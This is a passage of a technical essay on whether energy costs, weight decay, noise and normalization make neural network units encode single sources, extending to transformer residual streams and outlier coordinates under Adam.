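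The optimum contains at most two kinds of response. Each unit is a scaled copy of either

$$\alpha_+\max(0,\,x-\theta) \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha_-\max(0,\,\theta-x),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that all the units share. For a symmetric distribution the threshold is at the centre. In some cases the OFF response disappears, leaving units that are affine over the whole range of $x$. (The optimum can also be the mirror image, with only the OFF response left.)

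Which case applies depends on how often the variable sits at its minimum. Let $S$ be the probability that $x$ takes its lowest value, $x_{\min}$. ON-OFF splitting is better when

$$S < \frac{\langle x - x_{\min}\rangle^2}{\langle (x-x_{\min})^2\rangle},$$

and a single channel is better when $S$ exceeds the right side. This assumes that the ON response is the cheaper of the two single channels.

A variable uniform on $[-1,1]$ almost never takes its minimum value, and the right side is $3/4$, so it should have an ON-OFF pair. When the activity and readout penalties can trade off freely, splitting lowers the total cost from about $2.31\sqrt\lambda$ to $1.63\sqrt\lambda$. A variable that is either 0 or 1 should have a single channel if it is 0 more than half the time. For a variable that is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform on $[0,1]$, the switch to a single channel comes at $S =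 3/7$.

An ON-OFF pair has to put its threshold somewhere inside the variable's range, so if the variable is usually at its minimum, the OFF unit would be active most of the time. It takes less energy to keep all the units silent at the minimum and let their activity rise from there. Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain why dense signals in the retina have ON and OFF channels while sparse signals in the cortex often do not. Their derivation takes one step "slightly non-rigorously", in their words, but numerical optimization gives the same threshold. As they add more probability at zero, the OFF range shrinks and then vanishes at the predicted point.

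A variable is sparse in the sense used here if it is usually at its minimum, as the presence of an object is. Such a variable favours a single channel. A variable that is usually near zero but makes rare excursions in both directions is not sparse in this sense, because it is rarely at its minimum, and it is well suited to an ON-OFF pair. For sparse variables the best rectified code is affine anyway, so the assumption added in the correction would not rule it out, at least when there is only one variable.

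### Convexity and uniqueness leave the tie in place

Dorrell and colleagues also prove two general results that might seem to settle which rectified code a network should use. Both concern the *similarity matrix* $Q$, whose entries are the dot products of the activity patterns for each pair of inputs.

Training a wide, regularized ReLU network with one hidden layer is a convex problem when written in terms of the similarity matrix $Q$. Given two such networks with activities $Z$ and $\tilde Z$, Dorrell and colleagues build a third by scaling the first by $\sqrt{t}$ and the second by $\sqrt{1-t}$, for some $t$ between 0 and 1, and placing the units side by side. Its similarity matrix is the weighted average $tQ + (1-t)\tilde Q$. This works because scaling a ReLU unit's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, which is not true of GELU. The network must also be wide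 enough to hold both sets of units. For ReLU networks, they list penalties on the activity and the readout; their result for incoming weights assumes an affine layer.

Convexity makes every local optimum global, but there can still be many global optima. Applying the same construction to the two tied codes above, with $t = 1/2$, gives a network of eight units, four single-source and four mixed. Its energy is still $2/3$ and its squared readout size still 4. So the optimal networks include modular ones, mixed ones and blends of the two.

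The second result gives a condition under which the tuning of individual units is unique. If two codes have the same similarity matrix, one is a rotation of the other. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if the joint activity of the units is "rectangular enough", every rotation except a reshuffling of the units would make some activity negative. More precisely, the convex hull of the activity patterns must contain one of a family of ellipsoids centred on the mean activity, and the boundaries of the hull and the ellipsoid may touch only along the axes of the units. This condition is sufficient, and they conjecture that it is also necessary.

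For example, two units might each respond to a different stretch of a single variable, like place cells along a track. The tuning is unique when the stretches are far enough apart, but when they overlap too much, a rotation can produce two different tuning curves with the same similarities and no negative activity.

Both tied codes have unique tuning in this sense. Each unit is the only active one for some inputs, so a rotation that keeps those activity patterns nonnegative cannot have negative entries, and the only rotations without negative entries are permutations of the units. But the two codes have different similarity matrices. For the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the activity patterns have a dot product of 0 in the single-source code and $1/2$ in the mixed one. The uniqueness theorem only compares codes that share a similarity matrix, and in this example many matrices are optimal. A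 researcher can therefore use the theorem to show that a network's tuning is not an arbitrary choice of rotation, but not to show that the units are single-source.

### What could break the tie

The tie depends on sources being symmetric about zero, and sparse sources can break it in favour of single-source units. Neither paper works through a case with two sparse sources and rectified units, but a small calculation shows the effect. Suppose each source is independently 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and the total squared readout size is fixed at 4. A code with one unit per source needs no offset and has a total mean squared activity of 0.2. A code along the 45-degree axes represents the sum and difference of the sources. The sum is never negative and needs one unit, but the difference takes both signs and needs two. With the same total readout size and the best scaling, these three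 units have a total mean squared activity of about 0.28. This compares only two codes, so it does not prove that the modular one is optimal, but it suggests that the original conclusion is more likely to hold for sparse, one-sided sources than for the uniform ones in the paper's simulations.

The task can also break the tie in favor of mixed units. So far the readout has only had to recover the sources. Suppose each source is $+1$ or $-1$ and the network must also output their product, which is the XOR problem. A linear readout from single-source units can only add a function of $s_1$ to a function of $s_2$, and no such sum equals the product. A linear readout from the counterexample's four mixed units can produce it, because each unit is active for exactly one of the four inputs. A layer used to compute a nonlinear function of several sources may therefore need mixed units, even if they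 are less efficient.

Learning dynamics may also determine which code a network uses. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* describes work by Jarvis and colleagues (2025) on a version of XOR with a third input coordinate equal to $\Delta$ times the correct answer. They train a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and compare two solutions. One uses four kinds of unit, each tuned to one of the four input patterns. The other uses only two kinds, which read the third coordinate and ignore the first two. The network ends up with the solution it learns first, regardless of how the two solutions' final energies compare. This is the solution with four kinds of unit when $\Delta$ is very small, and the one with two kinds when $\Delta$ is large enough.

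*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network that learns a linear target, with both layers training at once. The network can build a linear function from ON-OFF pairs along many different directions, as long as their contributions add up correctly, so a continuum of solutions fits the target exactly. In most of them, the units do not line up with the target's direction. The paper examines which of these solutions stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches, and its title indicates that this depends on the initial weights. If the same holds with several sources, two runs of the same ReLU network could differ in how modular they are, even with identical data and penalties.

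## Does weight decay supply the energy cost?

The theorems assume an energy cost that penalizes both a network's activity and its weights. Ordinary training penalizes only the weights, through weight decay, so it supplies at most one of the two terms. The weight penalty encourages a network to encode different sources in perpendicular directions of activity. Those directions need not line up with individual units, so the weight penalty does not by itself favour single-source units. Only the activity penalty, combined with nonnegativity, favours aligning the directions with the units.

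### What the weight cost selects

Dorrell and colleagues separate the two costs in the proof of their range theorem. They write the activity as

$$z = \sum_j u_j\bar s_j + b,$$

where $\bar s_j$ is source $j$ with its mean removed and $u_j$, the *encoding* of that source, lists its weights on all the units. They hold the length of each encoding fixed and ask which directions make the weights smallest. The incoming weights have squared size $\sum_j|u_j|^2$ whatever the directions, so only the readout can vary.

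The smallest readout that recovers the sources has one row $U_j$ per source, which must satisfy $U_j\cdot u_j = 1$ and $U_j\cdot u_k = 0$ for every other source $k$. Each row therefore consists of $u_j/|u_j|^2$ plus a perpendicular part $U_j^\perp$ that cancels the other sources. This gives

$$\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2 = \sum_j\Big(\frac{1}{|u_j|^2} + |U_j^\perp|^2\Big) \;\geq\; \sum_j\frac{1}{|u_j|^2}.$$

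The two sides are equal when the encodings are perpendicular, because the readout then has nothing to cancel. For two encodings of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$, the squared size of the readout is $2/\sin^2\varphi$, which is 2 at 90 degrees, about 2.7 at 60 degrees and 4 at 45 degrees.

The lemma's title, "Modularising Minimises Weight Loss", is accurate because sources that share no units have perpendicular encodings, but every rotation of a modular code has them too. In the earlier two-unit example, the aligned and rotated codes have weights of the same size. They differ only in their biases, which affect the activity cost but not the weight cost.

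The proof also shows why the condition for modularity does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty, $\lambda$. If the condition holds, the modular code minimizes both costs at once, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If it fails for some mixture of sources, a network can lower the activity cost by building a new mixed unit from a small piece of each source's activity. The weight cost is already at its minimum, so this change leaves it the same to first order, and even a strong weight penalty cannot prevent mixing in this setting.

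The same is true of the four-unit ON-OFF code from the October 2026 correction. Each unit's incoming weight vector has length 1, as does its outgoing weight vector, so the squared weights add up to 8 at every angle. The weight cost therefore cannot break the tie between the code's single-source and mixed versions.

### Rescaling in a ReLU network

If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\gamma$, its activity grows by the same factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\gamma$ restores the output. Weight decay can therefore shrink the total without affecting what the network computes. Let $a$ be the unit's incoming weights and $c$ its outgoing weights. The penalty on them is

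$$\gamma^2|a|^2 + \frac{|c|^2}{\gamma^2},$$

which is smallest when the two terms are equal, where it comes to $2|a||c|$. For example, a unit with incoming weights of length 4 and outgoing weights of length 1 has a penalty of 17. Halving the former and doubling the latter reduces it to 8. At the optimum, then, weight decay on a ReLU layer amounts to a penalty of

$$2\sum_j |a_j||c_j|.$$

This sets the scale of each unit's activity but does not determine which axes the units encode. Suppose the layer must recover two sources, each uniform on $[-1,1]$. The table compares three codes, each at its best scaling. The second column leaves biases out of the penalty, and the third adds the squares of the hidden units' biases.

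| Code | Weight decay, biases exempt | Weight decay, hidden biases included | Activity cost at squared readout size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, one source per unit | 4 | 5.7 | 1.33 |
| Affine, rotated by 45° | 4 | 6.9 | 2.33 |
| ON-OFF pairs, any angle | 8 | 8 | 0.67 |

If weight decay doesn't apply to biases, the two affine codes have the same penalty, and no ReLU code has a lower one. To recover both sources, the layer must have an average slope of 1 from each source to its own output, so the two slopes must add up to 2. A unit contributes at most $|a_j||c_j|$ to that sum, and less if it is inactive for some inputs. The sum of products is therefore at least 2, and the penalty is at least 4.

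ON-OFF units need twice the weight because they are inactive half the time. In a ReLU layer, the activity cost therefore favours rectified pairs, whereas weight decay favours affine codes. The corrected theorem does not cover rectified pairs. It does cover affine codes, but weight decay leaves their orientation arbitrary.

### Biases and AdamW

Including the biases in weight decay changes the result. For an affine code with centred inputs, the part of the activity cost that depends on the axes is the sum of the squared biases, and weight decay on the biases penalises the same sum. In the table, this penalty breaks the tie in favour of one source per unit, and the affine code still has a lower cost than ON-OFF pairs. This is the most direct way weight decay might replace the activity cost.

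Training recipes often exempt biases from decay, however, and many of the language models described earlier have no biases in their linear layers. Weight decay does penalize the weights that turn a nearly constant input component into an offset. But if the component has size $m$, an offset of $b$ needs a weight of only $b/m$, so weight decay only weakly discourages offsets when $m$ is large.

The formulas above hold only approximately for AdamW, a widely used optimizer for transformers. Its predecessor, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, and would do the same to the gradient of a weight penalty included in the loss. AdamW instead shrinks every weight by a small fraction in a separate step. When training settles, this decay balances the rescaled gradient, so weights with larger typical gradients get a stronger effective penalty. The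 decay does not follow the gradient of any fixed penalty on the squared weights. The effective penalty does depend on the coordinates of individual weights, but nothing in the update ties those coordinates to sources.

### Removing one constraint at a time

Whittington and colleagues tested each ingredient in a small network close to the theory's setting. They drew six independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1, and mixed them into six inputs with a random orthogonal matrix. The network was linear, with one hidden layer of 188 units, and had to output six random linear combinations of the sources. The loss was the squared error plus penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. They trained each variant with five random seeds and 200,000 data points.

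Only networks with all three penalties developed single-source units. Without the activity cost, units mixed sources despite nonnegativity and a weight cost. This matches the lemma's prediction, because offsets then add no energy cost and nonnegativity no longer penalizes a rotation. Removing the weight cost also produced mixed units, since a network can then shrink its activity, which reduces how much any rotation can change the energy.

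In this experiment, neither the activity energy cost nor the weight energy cost was enough alone. The paper's wording is looser. It describes energy efficiency as "minimising either activity or weight energy", and its conclusion makes a similar statement.

### Why sparsity is a poor replacement

An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activities, is an alternative that depends on the axes even without nonnegativity. In the negative result for sparsity mentioned earlier, Whittington and colleagues tested this penalty on the same task at a range of strengths, and it did not produce single-source units. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights did not produce them either.

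Their explanation is geometric. Activity patterns with equal L1 cost form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. Independent uniform sources fill a square, which fits into the diamond best when its corners also point along the axes, so that every unit mixes the sources. Two units that each carry one source on $[-1,1]$ have a total mean absolute activity of 1, while the pair rotated by 45 degrees has 0.94. The corresponding ON-OFF codes have the same totals, because only one unit of each ON-OFF pair is active at a time. An L1 penalty would therefore break the tie between the two ON-OFF codes in favour of the mixed one.

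This seems to conflict with the result that range-independent sources also modularize under other activity norms, but that result assumes affine codes with a strict floor at zero. With this floor, the absolute value of an activity is the activity itself, and its mean is the bias when the sources are centred. The L1 penalty is then 2 for the aligned pair and 2.83 for the rotated pair, so it favours single-source units. A sparsity penalty can therefore replace the squared activity penalty in an affine code, but not the nonnegativity constraint.

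The effect of an L1 penalty also depends on the distribution of the sources. For sources with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, the mean absolute value is 0.71 standard deviations for a single source and 0.75 for an equal mixture of two, so an L1 penalty favours single-source units without any floor. The negative result applies to uniform sources like those in the experiment and should not count against sparsity penalties in general.

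### When the sources overlap in the data

So far, the sources have moved the data in perpendicular directions. When the directions are not perpendicular, the weight cost can discourage single-source units. *Convex Efficient Coding* studies an autoencoder that must reconstruct its input $x = Ds$ from nonnegative affine units. The columns of $D$ need not be perpendicular.

Let $K = D^\top D$ hold the dot products between the sources' directions in the data, and let $G = M^\top M$ hold the dot products between their encodings in the network. With the smallest weights that do the job, the weight cost is

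$$\operatorname{tr}(GK^{-1}) + \operatorname{tr}(KG^{-1}),$$

which is lowest when $G = K$. The weight cost thus encourages the network to copy the geometry of the data. Single-source units require perpendicular encodings, so the two aims conflict whenever the sources overlap. For two sources whose directions have length 1 and cosine $\rho$, copying the geometry costs 4, and the best perpendicular encoding costs $4/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. That is 4.6 for a cosine of 0.5 and 6.7 for 0.8.

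The activity cost pulls the other way, and Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact condition for which of them prevails. For two independent sources, each uniform on $[-1,1]$, it reduces to

$$|\rho|\Big(\frac43 + \frac{2\lambda}{1-\rho^2}\Big) < 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the optimum has single-source units only if the cosine between the directions is below about 0.29 (an angle of at least 73 degrees). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.61. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the limit rises toward 0.75 (41 degrees).

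This limit contradicts a conjecture by Whittington and colleagues, in their paper's appendix, that a weak enough weight penalty leads to single-source units for any embedding. They penalize only the readout weights in their argument, and the limit for these two sources is then 0.75 at every penalty strength. Weakening the penalty lets the readout weights grow and the activity shrink until the weight and activity terms in the loss balance again, so the weight term never becomes negligible.

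Overlap between the sources' directions in the data can also favour a single-source code. If no input has both sources low, a unit that carries their sum needs only a small offset, so the activity cost favours mixing. If the sources' directions also have a negative cosine, the weight cost favours units that carry the difference between the sources instead. These two pressures can cancel, leaving the single-source code as the optimum. Dorrell and colleagues give a numerical example in which this happens only with a particular amount of overlap.

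How much this matters depends on the data. Whittington and colleagues prove that random directions become nearly perpendicular as the number of data dimensions grows. Their typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt m$ in $m$ dimensions, or 0.03 for a thousand. Real sources overlap more than random directions do. For example, the brightness of a lamp and the brightness of a wall change many of the same pixels. But moderate overlap doesn't always prevent single-source units. They still appeared in the ablation above, where the sources' directions in the six-dimensional target space had cosines of around 0.4.

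### Noise as an activity cost

Training can also penalize activity without an explicit term for it in the loss. If a unit's noise grows with its activity, high activity makes the output less reliable, so training that reduces the error will also reduce unnecessary activity.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested this with a network of three hidden layers, each with 32 units. The network received four independent inputs, uniform between −2 and 2, and had to compute a different random nonlinear function of each. During training they added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, with variance $\sigma_n^2|z|^\alpha$, where $z$ is the unit's activity and $\sigma_n = 0.1$. The variance is constant for $\alpha = 0$ and proportional to activity for $\alpha = 1$, as in Poisson firing. For $\alpha = 2$, the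 standard deviation is proportional to activity.

They measured modularity by grouping units with similar incoming weights and checking whether the units formed four distinct groups. The networks split into four groups, one per input, when $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, but not when the noise was constant.

The reason is visible in the average squared error that the noise adds to the output. For one hidden layer it is

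$$\sigma_n^2\sum_j |c_j|^2\,|z_j|^\alpha,$$

where $c_j$ again holds the outgoing weights of unit $j$. When $\alpha = 0$ the activity drops out and the expression is ordinary weight decay on the readout. When $\alpha = 2$ it is a squared activity cost in which each unit's share depends on the size of its outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues summed this expression over the layers and used it as a penalty in place of the noise, and the four groups appeared again. Ordinary weight decay produced none.

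That last result bears on a possible exception to the rescaling argument. A ReLU unit's response is nonlinear only along the direction of its incoming weights, so weight decay might favour units tuned to individual sources when the target is nonlinear along those sources. The functions in this task were nonlinear in that way, but weight decay still did not separate the sources.

Unlike a plain activity penalty, the penalty for $\alpha = 2$ does not need a separate weight penalty. It depends on the product of a unit's activity and its outgoing weights, so the network cannot reduce it by dividing the activity by some factor and multiplying the weights by the same factor. Qian and colleagues also trained networks with a plain penalty on squared activity. These networks became modular too, but some of their units became permanently inactive. The product penalty avoids this because it barely affects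 a unit whose outgoing weights are near zero.

But the noise does not remove the ambiguity between ON-OFF codes. When the task is only to recover two uniform sources, the single-source and mixed pairs have the same product penalty and the same activity cost. Tasks with a separate nonlinear function for each source do not have this tie, because a rotated layer fits them less well.

The experiment also departs from the theory by using a leaky ReLU, which passes on a tenth of any negative input, so the units' outputs could be negative. A linear network without biases, trained with $\alpha = 2$ noise to copy its inputs, did not become modular. Under the product penalty, networks with tanh or sigmoid units were less modular than those with ReLU. These results suggest that a strongly asymmetric response may be enough for modularity without strict nonnegativity, although this does not follow from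 the theorems.

Qian and colleagues also tested a version of the main task in which two of the four functions applied to 45-degree mixtures of two inputs. With the product penalty, the first layer combined those two inputs, and the later layers separated into four groups that matched the variables the functions needed. This is evidence against the possibility that units in the main task, where each input was already a single source, simply lined up with the inputs. The data requirement is a more serious concern, because the number of training examples needed before modular structure appeared grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

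### What large models use

Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, is the most familiar technique with a similar effect. Silencing a unit with probability $p$ adds an error with mean square $pz^2$, which grows with activity as $\alpha = 2$ noise does. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, dropout with a probability of 0.05, which gives five times the noise variance of their main setting, also promoted modular connections.

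Dropout was standard in early transformers, but many developers of large language models now leave it out of pretraining. The original transformer also applied it to the output of each sublayer rather than to the nonnegative hidden units of the feedforward layers. Dropout on sublayer outputs penalizes activity, but their coordinates can be negative, so they lack the lower bound that the theory needs.

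Explicit activity penalties are common in the small networks used to test the theory, and variational autoencoders include a related cost in their loss. Developers usually train large language models with weight decay but without a penalty on the squared activity of hidden units. Individual models may be exceptions, so anyone applying the theory to a particular model has to check how it was trained.

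## What layer normalization and the residual stream do to the constraints

In a transformer, the feedforward layer is part of a block that normalizes its input and adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. The theorems include neither operation. Normalization removes the energy differences between codes and changes what weight decay does. The residual stream can have negative values, and rotating its axes doesn't necessarily change what the network computes.

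### Where to look for units in a transformer block

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers for each token. This vector is the residual stream. In the common pre-norm design, a block updates it in two rounds:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + W_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h') + b\big).$$

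In the first round, the block normalizes a copy of the stream and passes it to attention, which moves information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies the normalized vectors by a matrix $W_V$, averages the results over tokens with weights that depend on the input, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. The block then adds the heads' outputs to the stream.

In the second round, the block normalizes the updated stream, passes the result through the feedforward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), and adds the output to the stream.

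We could therefore look for single-source units in the residual stream, the normalized vector, the averages inside the attention heads, or the MLP's hidden layer. Only the hidden layer has an activation function that could keep its units nonnegative. Attention weights are never negative, but the vectors they average can have negative entries. The axes within a head are also arbitrary, because for any rotation $R$, replacing $W_V$ with $RW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OR^\top$ changes neither the head's output nor the sum of its squared weights.

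### What normalization does to a code

Most transformers use one of two kinds of normalization. LayerNorm, in the form given in *Don't be lazy* (2025), is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ entries of $h$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $g$ and $b$ are a learned gain and bias for each coordinate. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

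$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^2+\epsilon}}.$$

LayerNorm can turn a nonnegative code into one with negative entries. It subtracts the mean, which makes the entries sum to zero, so some must be negative unless they are all equal. For example, $(3,1,0,0)$ has mean 1 and becomes $(2,0,-1,-1)$. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$, gives about $(1.63, 0, -0.82, -0.82)$ before gain and bias. RMSNorm keeps the signs and gives about $(1.90, 0.63, 0, 0)$ for the same vector, but its output is nonnegative only if the residual stream already was.

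LayerNorm's learned bias $b$ could make every coordinate positive, but nothing in training favors this. The next matrix turns the bias into a constant, $W_{\text{in}}b$, which can serve as an offset for hidden units that lack their own bias, whether or not the normalized coordinates are positive.

Normalization also fixes the vector's length. Before the gain and bias, the squares of its entries add up to $d$ (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$), which is 4 for both results above. An activity penalty on this vector would therefore be the same for every input and every code, so it could not favour single-source units. The gains can shrink the vector, but the next weights can grow to compensate. The theory bounds the readout to prevent this kind of rescaling.

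Normalization also mixes sources. Suppose a two-dimensional stream carries $s_1$ on one coordinate and $s_2$ on the other. After RMSNorm, the first coordinate is

$$\frac{s_1}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}.$$

For $s_1=1$, the normalized first coordinate is 1.41 when $s_2=0$ and 1 when $s_2=1$, so it now depends on both sources. The effect is much weaker if a constant component dominates the vector's length. With a third coordinate fixed at 10, the same change in $s_2$ alters the first coordinate by about half a percent. A normalized code can therefore be close to affine, but only if the length of the residual stream vector varies little between inputs.

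### Weight decay when normalization removes the scale

If a normalization directly follows a weight matrix $W$, it removes any factor $c>0$ by which $W$ is multiplied. The loss $L$ then satisfies $L(cW)=L(W)$, and the weights are called *scale-invariant*. A penalty on the size of $W$ then cannot favour one function over another, because the network can shrink $W$ without changing the function it computes.

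Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that weight decay still affects training. Only the direction of scale-invariant weights affects the network's output, and a step of a given length turns a short weight vector further than a long one. By keeping the weights short, decay raises the *effective learning rate*, which measures how fast their direction changes. In an image classification experiment in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate of a network without weight decay fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. With decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled learning rate changes.

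Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out where this process settles for AdamW. They assume that noise dominates the updates, and their predictions held up well in real networks. For a scale-invariant weight vector with $C$ entries, learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the length and the angle turned per step approach

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

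where $\beta_1$ sets how long Adam averages its gradients. With $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta_1=0.9$, the weights turn by about 0.1 degrees per step. Doubling the decay makes them turn 41 percent faster.

In a pre-norm transformer, this argument applies exactly to only a few weights, because normalization comes before the main matrices rather than after them. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes exact scale invariance in its theory but calls this a "strong idealisation". The assumption holds for the query and key matrices in models with QK-Norm, an extra normalization of queries and keys. For these matrices, weight decay changes the length of the weights but does not directly affect their direction, according to *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026).

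Elsewhere, the scale of the weights affects the model's output. Doubling $W_{\text{out}}$ doubles one MLP's contribution to the stream relative to every other contribution. Doubling both $W_V$ and $W_O$ quadruples a head's contribution. The scale of the final output matrix determines how confident the model's predictions are.

We can still rescale many weights together without changing the output, provided that the model does not reuse its token embeddings as its output matrix. If we multiply the embeddings and everything else that writes to the stream by the same factor, the whole stream scales by that factor and each later normalization removes it. This weakens the theory's bound on the readout, because weight decay can shrink every $W_{\text{out}}$ at once without requiring any hidden unit to be more active.

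The effective learning rate also explains most of what weight decay does to a transformer's loss. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained one model with weight decay and one without. They adjusted the second model's learning rate at each step so the ratio of learning rate to weight size matched the first model's. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, which is less than the 0.011 to 0.016 change in loss from changing only the random seed in their 124-million-parameter model.

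Scale invariance cannot fully explain this match. Liu and colleagues made a model without QK-Norm more scale-invariant by fixing its normalization gains, and the match in their related tests became about 3.5 times worse. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that weight decay helps language models by changing the training dynamics and is "never useful as an explicit regularizer".

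These experiments make it risky to treat weight decay in a transformer as the theory's weight cost. Weight decay could still affect how units divide up the sources, because the experiments concern the loss, and two networks with the same loss can have very different units, as the tied ON-OFF codes show.

### Why the residual stream has no natural axes

The residual stream can take either sign, because no activation function acts on it. Its axes are arbitrary too, since we can rotate it without changing the network's function. Let $R$ be a rotation of the $d$-dimensional stream. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $RW$, and every matrix that reads from it with $WR^\top$. The embeddings and any biases that write to the stream rotate too. The stream is then $Rh$ instead of $h$, with the same length, so an RMSNorm with one gain $\alpha$ for all coordinates gives

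$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rh) = \alpha\frac{Rh}{\mathrm{rms}(h)} = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

The next matrix, $WR^\top$, undoes the rotation, so its output is the same as before.

The symmetry holds despite separate gains for each coordinate, because we can multiply each column of the next matrix by the corresponding gain and set the gains to 1. We can also absorb LayerNorm's bias into the next layer's bias, adding one if the layer has none. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the matrices that write to the stream can do it in advance. The stream then always has mean zero, and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm.

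With a single gain, rotation also leaves the sum of squared entries in every matrix unchanged, so the weight decay penalty does not depend on the choice of axes. Separate gains make the penalty depend somewhat on the axes, but that dependence is unrelated to the sources.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry by rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the stream in a trained 200-million-parameter model with a single-gain RMSNorm. The loss changed far less than it does between random seeds, so rounding errors do not break the symmetry in practice.

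### Evidence that the axes are special anyway

A few coordinates of the residual stream are often far larger than the rest. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would usually spread over many coordinates. In large transformers, Tim Dettmers found values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. In the smaller model of Elhage and colleagues, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had an absolute value above 6 somewhere in the test data.

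They also measured the *kurtosis*, or tail heaviness, of the coordinates in each token's vector. A vector pointing in a random direction in a high-dimensional space has coordinates that look like Gaussian samples, with a kurtosis of 3. The model's vectors had a much higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the original axes were special.

To find out why, they trained modified models. Replacing LayerNorm with the rotation-symmetric RMSNorm left the heavy tails in place. They then inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, using either the same rotation everywhere or a different one at each place. Both models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. With one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used, but with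 separate rotations they nearly vanished. The large coordinates therefore appear to depend on many layers using the same axes.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed the Adam optimizer. Suppose the gradient is $(3,1)$. Ordinary gradient descent moves along $(3,1)$ whatever coordinates we use. Adam's rescaling makes the first step equally large in both coordinates, so it moves along $(1,1)$. If we choose coordinates with one axis along the gradient, Adam moves along the gradient. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating the parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards gives the same model with stochastic gradient descent but a different one with Adam.

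Later experiments mostly support this explanation. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising a constant in Adam's denominator, which makes Adam less adaptive, reduced large features in pre-norm transformers with 130 million parameters. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running estimates in a rotated basis to prevent outlier coordinates. *S2D* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that kurtosis passes 100 under Adam but stays much lower under stochastic gradient descent, and that training in a rotated basis removes the outliers without hurting performance.

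The results for Muon, a newer optimizer, are less clear. Rotating the gradient matrix rotates Muon's update in the same way, so Muon should not favour any axes of the residual stream. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), a study of model distillation and compression, compared Muon with Adam on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on two.

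Adam does benefit from some axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 with its whole parameter vector rotated, and Adam did significantly worse. That rotation mixes weights from all over the network, whereas Elhage and colleagues rotated only the stream and left each layer's coordinates alone. Adam may therefore need the coordinates of individual weight matrices but not those of the stream. The benefit also varies by architecture and layer. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotation hardly affected a ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, while in transformers it did the most damage when applied to the matrices that produce attention's values.

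### What the outlier coordinates carry

Some outlier coordinates carry almost no information about the input. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) removed the largest coordinate from the input to the token-mixing layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 15.7 to 449. Setting the coordinate to its average over tokens instead gave a perplexity of only 16.9, so the model depended on the coordinate being large but hardly on how it varied. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) likewise traces most outliers to a shift in the mean, except at its early checkpoint.

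McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied the most extreme cases, which usually occur at the first token. In a model with 51 million parameters, the largest coordinate was number 207 with one random seed and number 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained with different seeds, had no top-three coordinates in common. Within one trained model, the same three coordinates were the largest across ten unrelated passages of text. So chance determines which axis becomes special, and the text seems to have little effect.

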